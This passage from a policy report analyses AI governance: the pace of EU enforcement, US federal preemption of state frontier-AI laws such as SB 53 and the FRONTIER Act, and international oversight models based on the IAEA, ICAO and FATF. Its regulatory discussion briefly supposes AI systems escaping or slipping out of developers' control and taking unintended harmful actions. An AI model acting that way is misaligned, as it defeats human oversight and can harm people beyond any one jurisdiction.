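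The same precedent supports Voss's complaint about speed. The Commission opened the case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029, after both companies had replaced the models involved several times. Binding commitments on how they isolate agents during tests could take effect much sooner and would also cover the next models.

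## National and state powers over the same developer in the United States

A single EU regulation divides AI oversight between the EU institutions and the member states. The United States has no equivalent, so California and the federal government can both make demands of the same developer. Much of the debate in Washington is about whether California should have to stop making its own demands.

### Floors, ceilings and interstate commerce

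Valid federal law overrides state law, so Congress can displace state rules on any subject within its powers. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that states can exceed. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, for instance, and California's is more than twice that. Under ceiling preemption, states can't add requirements of their own. Since 1978 they have been unable to regulate airline fares, even to protect passengers.

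A court will also set aside a state law if a company can't obey both it and federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. But only a statute, or regulations that a statute authorises, can displace state law in this way, so a president can't do it with an executive order alone.

Even where Congress has passed no law, courts read its constitutional power over interstate commerce as implying a modest limit on state laws that burden that commerce. Courts nearly always strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test the Supreme Court set in 1970.

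A 2023 Supreme Court case about pork suggests that state AI laws would usually survive constitutional challenges over their effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farms elsewhere. Pork producers argued that this effect was almost enough by itself to make the law unconstitutional, and every justice rejected the argument. The justices split on how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so a challenge on that basis remains possible. It would probably be harder to win against the frontier AI acts, because they treat local and outside developers alike and several of the companies they burden most are Californian.

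### Three state acts with national reach

The RAISE Act covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, even without an office there. Offering New Yorkers a chatbot over the internet is probably enough. The definition of a frontier developer in California's SB 53 doesn't depend on where the company is based either. A company could try to avoid both laws by refusing customers in the two states, but no leading developer is likely to give up those markets.

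The main duty in California's SB 53, to publish a safety framework, is also hard to confine to one state. The framework describes how a company manages its models everywhere, and once the company publishes it, people in other states can read it too. SB 53 therefore already gives some protection to Americans whose own states have passed no similar law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
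| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

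In all three states, the attorney general brings the main enforcement cases. The acts differ mostly in details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A company that wants a single procedure will probably use New York's deadline everywhere, so the strictest state on each point can set the national rule.

### The case for federal primacy

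Supporters of federal control rely on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first point, that AI development is interstate, is hardly disputed. A company can train a model in one state and sell it in all fifty. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). This gives Congress a good reason to regulate development, but it doesn't mean states must stop, since the pork case shows that a state can regulate what comes into its market.

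The second premise, that the federal government holds the security information, is true for the most dangerous tests. This is a strong argument against letting each of the fifty states decide whether a model is safe to release. But California does not need classified information to require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The third premise, that fifty regimes would be costly, gets the most attention and has the weakest evidence. In a March statement quoted in Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026), the White House said that conflicting state laws would undermine innovation. The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports its estimate that preempting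 state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

However, about $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and provides almost no information about what a developer spends on lawyers, testers and reports. No one seems to have published a measurement of the cost of complying with SB 53, which has been in force for only eleven months.

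CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. What matters more than the number of laws is how much they overlap. Suppose the first state's law costs a company C to obey, and each further state adds a fraction f of that. The total for n states is

C × (1 + (n − 1) × f).

If the laws are nearly identical and f is 0.05, fifty states' laws cost the developer 3.45 times as much as one state's. If f is 0.5, they cost 25.5 times as much.

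For frontier developers, f is probably low so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both still bills at the time, and a Michigan bill would all require developers to publish safety and security protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on such documents. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

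CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives better examples from consumer law. Some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He also warns that small firms may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. These are good reasons to harmonise the rules for consumer services, but they apply less to the frontier acts, whose heavier duties cover only developers with revenue above $500 million.

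### The case for the states

The simplest argument for state law is that Congress has not acted. A bipartisan package of eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In December, Fiefia, Schruers and the privacy lawyer Alan Butler discussed preemption on a panel, and none of them was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

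*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI.

Fiefia also argues that states are "laboratories of democracy", which can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. The sponsors of the main House proposal in June said it would turn leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. This is some direct evidence that Congress borrows from the states, but not that the borrowed rules work, because two of the three frontier acts aren't in force yet. When states copy each other's laws, they keep compliance costs low but also produce less variety to learn from.

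Finally, supporters of state law argue that AI changes too fast for Congress to freeze state law. Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI". A three-year freeze imposed in December 2023 would be expiring now and would have blocked all three frontier acts. One reply is that a freeze does less damage if Congress passes good federal rules at the same time. The content of those rules therefore matters as much as the length of the freeze.

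### Federal pressure without a statute

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrict state AI laws in a similar way without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge those laws in court.

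Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to the part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme not needed to build networks. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants as well. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone.

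Politicians from both parties opposed the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order "can't block states", and he was right about the law. The task force can sue a state, but it has to identify the statute or part of the Constitution that the state has violated. Six Democratic senators later introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop the order from taking effect.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a uniform, "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework itself displaced no state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy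 Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to do this. By late November no court had ruled on the displacement theory.

Informal pressure may have worked better. Fiefia introduced a Utah frontier AI bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. In February the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter, which had no legal force, saying that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Opposing the White House on this issue didn't end Fiefia's career, and he went on to unseat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

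### The June draft and the July bill

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have put CAISI, the federal testing centre, in charge of setting standards and overseeing audits, and raised its funding from $15 million to $100 million a year. Private organisations licensed by CAISI would have assessed large developers. The draft relied on civil penalties and court injunctions for enforcement.

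In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from passing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would have "federalized" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, and preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The state's version would have lost its force in either case.

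Trahan's office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. But under that act, states can generally set stricter limits on pollution from factories, while the draft would have stopped them from setting stricter rules for developing AI.

In a letter opposing the freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that companies would use it in court to challenge other state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make the draft harmful overall.

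Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The June draft and the July bill are easy to confuse. In Keith's account of the December panel, Fiefia criticises three-year preemption in a proposed "Frontier AI Act". The three-year limit is in the June draft, whose freeze Fiefia had opposed in the letter. The July bill's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date, so a state legislator who worries mainly about duration should have disliked the July bill more.

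### What states would have gained and lost in July

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license private verification organisations. The largest developers would have to hire one of these organisations, which would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This threshold is very loose, since two honest assessors could easily disagree about the benefits.

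If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. None of the three state acts includes a comparable power.

The federal duties are stronger than the states' in other ways too:

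- Penalties reach $1 million per violation per day. Missing a deadline by 30 days could cost $30 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million.
- A loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted a similar difference between the June draft and the state laws.
- The duties of a large developer depend partly on spending. A company with revenue of $100 million that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a framework. In California it would not.

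The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It isn't clear what "new" means. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, says the bill would preempt new state laws, which might leave SB 53 in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. A court would have to choose between these readings, though if the sponsors wanted to displace all three laws, they could have left out "new".

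A more serious problem is that the bill's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while its preemption clause protects anyone who trains an AI model of any size. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and it turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The company would have no reporting duties under the bill, and no state could impose any. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would grow as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing. Limiting the preemption clause to companies that have federal duties would fix most of this problem.

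State attorneys general could enforce the federal act if they opted in. The argument for this is that a single standard with several enforcers still works when one of them is passive. But the federal Attorney General could take over enforcement. Once the federal government sued a developer, no state could start a case over the same violation, and any case a state had already begun would pause. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file first and settle cheaply.

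Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's protections for employees who report catastrophic risks would probably remain in force because they fall outside the three areas.

### Testing the line between development and use

Under the June draft, the federal government would regulate how companies develop models, and states would regulate what happens once a model is deployed. This division is unclear in three common situations.

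Suppose a hospital group in Ohio downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, meaning it trains the model further, on its own patient notes. Ohio wants the group to test the result for dangerous advice. The June draft seems to preserve Ohio's power to require this, because the original developer has already deployed the model. But the group is also developing a new version, and a law about testing that version looks like a law about development.

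The July bill handles this better. Its restricted areas mostly concern catastrophic risk, so Ohio could require the test. A rule requiring the hospital to report safety incidents would be more open to legal challenge, because the bill counts anyone who trains a model as a developer and its clause on incident reporting is broad. Ohio might have to defend that rule in court, but it would probably win because the bill also protects state rules on how organisations use AI.

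The July bill, like the state acts, counts only release to third parties as deployment. A state power that begins at deployment therefore does not apply when a company uses an unreleased model only to write its own code. Under the July bill, reports about internal risks would go to the Commerce Department, and California could no longer demand them.

The case for federal control is good here, because an escaped model would not stay in California. A second overseer is also most useful here, since no customer or outside researcher can see what is happening. California could keep receiving a copy of each federal report at almost no cost to the company.

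Frequent updates make it even harder to distinguish regulating a model's use from regulating its development. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot every two weeks, and a state forbids chatbots from coaching adults through extreme diets. The state has regulated use if the company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, but it has in effect regulated the development of the next version if the company has to retrain the model. The same law could therefore regulate either use or development, depending on how the company chooses to comply.

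For federal purposes only, the July bill would require a developer to publish a new report after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The state's diet rule would stay in force whether the company used a filter or retraining, because the rule has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

In all three situations, listing the subjects that belong to the federal government is easier than identifying when development ends. A list also makes it easier for legislators to check whether the federal government does something useful about each subject it takes away from the states.

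### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's experience shows that a state gets little protection from federal pressure by regulating mainly the use of AI rather than its development. The state's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It required companies that use AI for these decisions to assess the effects, and developers to give those companies information about the system's risks. Most of these requirements concerned use, which nearly everyone in the debate says states should control.

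The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued anyway. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC says it removes many important safety and testing requirements.

Some people in Colorado wanted to change the original act before the lawsuits, so the lawsuits do not fully explain why it changed. Polis had reservations when he signed it, businesses had been asking for changes since 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it from February to June 2026. The federal pressure probably helped those who already wanted a weaker law, but nobody can tell how much.

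Opponents of state regulation can cite Colorado as a state that wrote a law it couldn't implement. Supporters can answer that Colorado corrected its mistake within two years, while a mistake in a federal ceiling would bind every state until Congress acted again. Because the original duties never took effect, there is no evidence of what they would have cost companies or how much discrimination they would have prevented.

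The duties that Colorado's original act placed on developers might have counted as regulating development under the June draft. The July bill would not have preempted them, because discrimination in hiring doesn't meet the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### The shift to a federal floor

On November 19, Trahan announced a revision of the FRONTIER Act that makes its standards a minimum for state law instead of a maximum. The act would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in force. Within weeks, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws.

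| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who audits or tests | Who can block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Licensed private organisations | Courts, for breaches | No state rules on development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Under Secretary | Private auditors and licensed organisations | Commerce Secretary, in emergencies | No new duties in three areas, with no expiry date |
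| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce regulator, but no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Federal government | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator | Independent verification organisations | Federal government, whose approval developers need before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federal government, with binding safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws survive |

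The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, much of the regulation of developers would still come from state law.

A federal floor avoids the worst risk of federal action, which is that Congress passes a weak law and stops states from improving on it. It does less to reduce duplication. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a reply to Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier AI framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it unifies the rules and preempts state law. That argument will be stronger if the number of state laws grows. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*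 that Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and that states may move faster than Congress.

Somebody also has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal rule requires a report on every loss of control within 72 hours, and a state rule requires one within 24 hours but only if someone was hurt. The state rule is stricter on timing but covers fewer incidents. The simplest solution is to compare the laws duty by duty, so that the company reports every incident within 72 hours and those that caused injuries within 24. Congress could reduce the paperwork by creating one reporting form that every state must accept.

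None of these bills is close to becoming law, and any that are unfinished will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That leaves them four short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. President Trump's administration has asked for uniform national rules, so he has little reason to sign a bill that leaves SB 53 in place unless he gets something in return. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

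## International bodies that check governments or firms

Congress can set minimum standards for all fifty states because federal law binds them without their consent. Nobody has that authority over the United States, China and France, so an international body can check only what governments have agreed to let it check. Some bodies send inspectors to the sites where dangerous work happens, while others examine the national regulators that oversee companies. The difference matters for AI because a government that would never let foreign inspectors into its leading developers might let them question its regulator.

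### Inspecting sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. A country without nuclear weapons declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. IAEA inspectors then visit the power stations and laboratories, measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. If the measurements don't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions.

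An AI version of the IAEA would probably start with data centres. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, which may make large projects easier to track. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. If someone stole about 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, the accounts would show a gap. Counting models wouldn't reveal that someone had copied one, because the original would still be there.

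The nuclear system also exempts the kind of country that would matter most for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five states it recognises as nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI treaty with the same exemption would cover countries such as Norway and Kenya but not the leading developers in the United States and China.

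The need to protect secrets is another obstacle to international inspection. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that some states probably used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Similarly, an inspector who knows enough to judge a frontier model's safety may also learn how its developer trained it. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed nuclear sites that Iraq had hidden, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from member states, and showed it to only a few staff under confidentiality agreements. Trager and colleagues expect similar precautions to help with AI, but they doubt that leading states would share everything a good safety standard needs.

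### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues therefore want an international body to certify countries instead of companies. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had already proposed an International AI Organization in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They expected governments to resist giving it authority, particularly where AI affects national security, and suggested that it start as a place for debate and take on regulation later. Trager and colleagues give an organisation of the same name a narrower job and a way to make governments want to join. Their plan has four steps:

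1. Standards. The organisation works with national regulators to write minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. National law. Each government puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies.
3. Certification. The organisation audits each country. It checks both that the law exists and that the regulator can enforce it, and then certifies the country or refuses to.
4. Trade. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export chips to them.

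Suppose a developer moves to a country with no AI law, and the organisation refuses to certify that country. The developer can still train models there, but customers in certified countries can't buy them. A local carmaker that uses the developer's model to design brakes can't export its cars to those countries either, and chip makers may stop deliveries. These restrictions give the government a reason to pass a law, even if it doesn't care about the risk.

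Under this plan, international bodies take over writing standards and begin auditing regulators. National authorities continue to license, inspect and punish companies.

As an example of a standard, Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system for frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed developers. For models, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 training operations, though they expected the number to change. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in the American state acts. Neither the United States nor the EU licenses frontier developers in this way, so neither would qualify today. More countries would qualify under a more modest standard, such as a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit.

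Governments often avoid punishing each other because doing so hurts their own trade too. In the stricter version of the plan, a country has to write the trade bans into its own law to get its certificate. Enforcement then happens by default, and a government has to change the rules to avoid it. But if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, which would cost less than building a regulator and might be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to a lift company's, and remarked that a sign saying the house's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

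Large countries would keep foreign inspectors out of their developers' offices. The national regulator would examine the models, and international auditors would check the regulator's work. This protects secrets, but the auditors would have to judge that work without seeing most of the evidence the regulator used.

### Results in aviation, shipping and finance

Trager and colleagues modelled their plan on three existing systems. In each, an international body assesses governments and leaves punishment to others.

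| Body | What it checks | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well governments oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control | Countries that restrict flights |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether governments apply its shipping rules | Ports that inspect, detain or refuse ships |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Laws against money laundering, and how well they work | Banks, investors and other governments |

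ICAO's audits have led some countries to improve. An audit in 2015 found a serious weakness in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new routes by Thai carriers, and that December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's safety rating, which had a similar effect. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the rating until 2025. Kyrgyzstan, which fixed a serious problem after a 2016 audit, received more help than pressure. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its staff on site.

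Worldwide accident figures are less useful for judging ICAO's audits. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But ICAO began its compulsory audits only in 1999, and better engines, radar and training would have made flying much safer without the audits.

In shipping, the effect of the IMO's audits is hard to separate from that of port inspections. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country with lenient rules, so European ports began sharing their inspections of foreign ships in 1982, before the IMO's audits became compulsory in 2016. The ports also publish a ranking of countries by how their ships perform. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register many foreign-owned ships, have long been in its top category.

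The FATF has the best figures. According to Trager and colleagues, 36 percent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76 percent did in 2022, but it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. The FATF's own 2022 review assessed countries' laws separately from their practice. About half of countries had adequate rules for identifying a company's real owners, but only 9 percent were effective in this area. An AI body that certified countries on the text of their laws could easily approve many that were ineffective in practice.

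The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine anyone, but it puts countries with weak controls against money laundering on a public "grey list". Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The prospect of that loss gives a small economy that depends on foreign banks a strong incentive to improve its controls.

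Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 research review by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that treaties with a trade component are more likely to work. The review found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. However, a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty that uses trade restrictions as a punishment. The review's finding that enforcement mechanisms may improve other treaties supports the plan better.

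### Four possible institutions

Certification is only one job an international body could do. Ho and colleagues list eight functions and group them into four institutions.

| Institution | Functions | Existing examples | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel | Political interference, too little research |
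| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, monitor compliance, control inputs such as chips | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | Getting countries to join, keeping up with AI |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced AI, give countries access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Access to models, drawing researchers away from developers |

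Ho and colleagues propose giving most of the oversight to the Governance Organization. Its monitoring could range from collecting governments' own reports, to auditing regulators, to inspecting data centres. They expect agreement to become harder as the monitoring becomes more intrusive.

Of the proposed international bodies, a scientific commission is the closest to existing. In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened applications for a scientific panel of 40 experts, which he described in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems* as the world's "early warning system and evidence engine". Such a panel can tell governments what a model might do, but it can't make a developer change anything.

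Besides governing AI, the Collaborative would pool money from governments and companies to develop or buy advanced systems and supply them to countries that private developers serve badly. Ho and colleagues suggest that access could also be a reward for joining a safety agreement, and that experts could use the shared systems to repair weaknesses in vital software before attackers find them. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) later presented a blueprint in which Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and several European and Canadian institutes called for countries to develop AI jointly by pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent.

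The main difficulty is that a system good enough to defend computer networks is probably also good enough to attack them, and each additional member with deep access makes a leak more likely. Ho and colleagues therefore consider excluding countries likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. Access as a reward for joining would appeal most to countries without a leading developer, while the United States and China, whose membership matters most, would gain the least from it.

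### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp use the history of trade, climate and other treaties to work out what governments gain and lose by putting a subject under a single body.

The most important gain from a central body is authority. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, although these are strong greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. Something similar could happen in AI if one body urged developers to publish their models' weights to help poorer countries while another tried to stop dangerous models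 from spreading.

A single body also saves money, particularly for small countries and charities that can't send an expert to every meeting. And it can limit forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. For example, rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But forum shopping sometimes helps. When talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban in another.

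The most obvious drawback is slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. But Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944, at President Roosevelt's invitation. However, Cihon, Maas and Kemp expect progress to be difficult when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest, or know much more about it, and both are true of AI.

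Central bodies can also be hard to reform. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to change how it made its rules. With a single central body, a company that wants weaker rules needs to lobby only that body, and if it fails publicly, governments may be unwilling to try again.

Countries setting up an international body also have to choose between many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept most of its duties non-binding so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States did join, but it has since left the agreement twice.

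A reasonable response is to let membership vary by function. Nearly every country could join a system for sharing warnings about incidents, because it would require little of them. A smaller group could accept audits of their regulators. This arrangement would have less authority than a single body, but the smaller group could adopt strict rules without waiting for the most reluctant country.

### Three calls in the autumn of 2026

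Governments and the UN made three proposals for international oversight between September and November 2026. None would let an international body approve or block a model's release.

| Proposal | What would move to the international level | What would stay national |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway (September 21) | Setting standards, enabling verification, calling states together when models cross capability thresholds | Making companies test their models, deciding on release, punishing breaches |
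| Paris Call (November 9) | A shared evaluation framework, a public collection of test results, incident warnings | Deciding on release, punishing breaches, liability law, channels for whistleblowers |
| UN secretary-general (November 23) | Common safety standards, comparable risk assessments, minimum requirements for independent oversight | Choosing how to regulate, testing AI in local conditions |

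President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds at which states would meet. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

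Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's text doesn't specify whether inspectors would visit data centres or audit regulators, and that choice will largely determine who is willing to join. Stubb also prefers something like the IAEA inside the UN, but he told Politico he was open to other forms so that people don't reject the body just because of its link to the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* interprets this remark as a reference to President Trump.

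The United States opposed the general idea before this proposal was made. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that a year later Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

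Governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France organised. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promise to publish known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will develop a common evaluation framework, using the work of the existing network of AI institutes, and put non-sensitive results in a public collection. Governments also promise to clarify who pays when AI causes large-scale damage across borders.

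Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting but said states could monitor models in different ways. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. All of them except France had also backed the September call.

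At a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he did not want to impose one model on every country and had proposed a fund to help countries build their own capacity. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that by the end of the summit, the formal request was only that members "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before the proposed deadline.

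The September and November declarations are fairly compatible. Many of the same governments support both, and a common evaluation framework would help any later institution. The choice of forum is less settled. Guterres wants the UN to lead, Britain plans to raise AI at the G20 in 2027, and China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, so a government that dislikes one set of rules will have others to choose from.

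### If the leading states refuse to join

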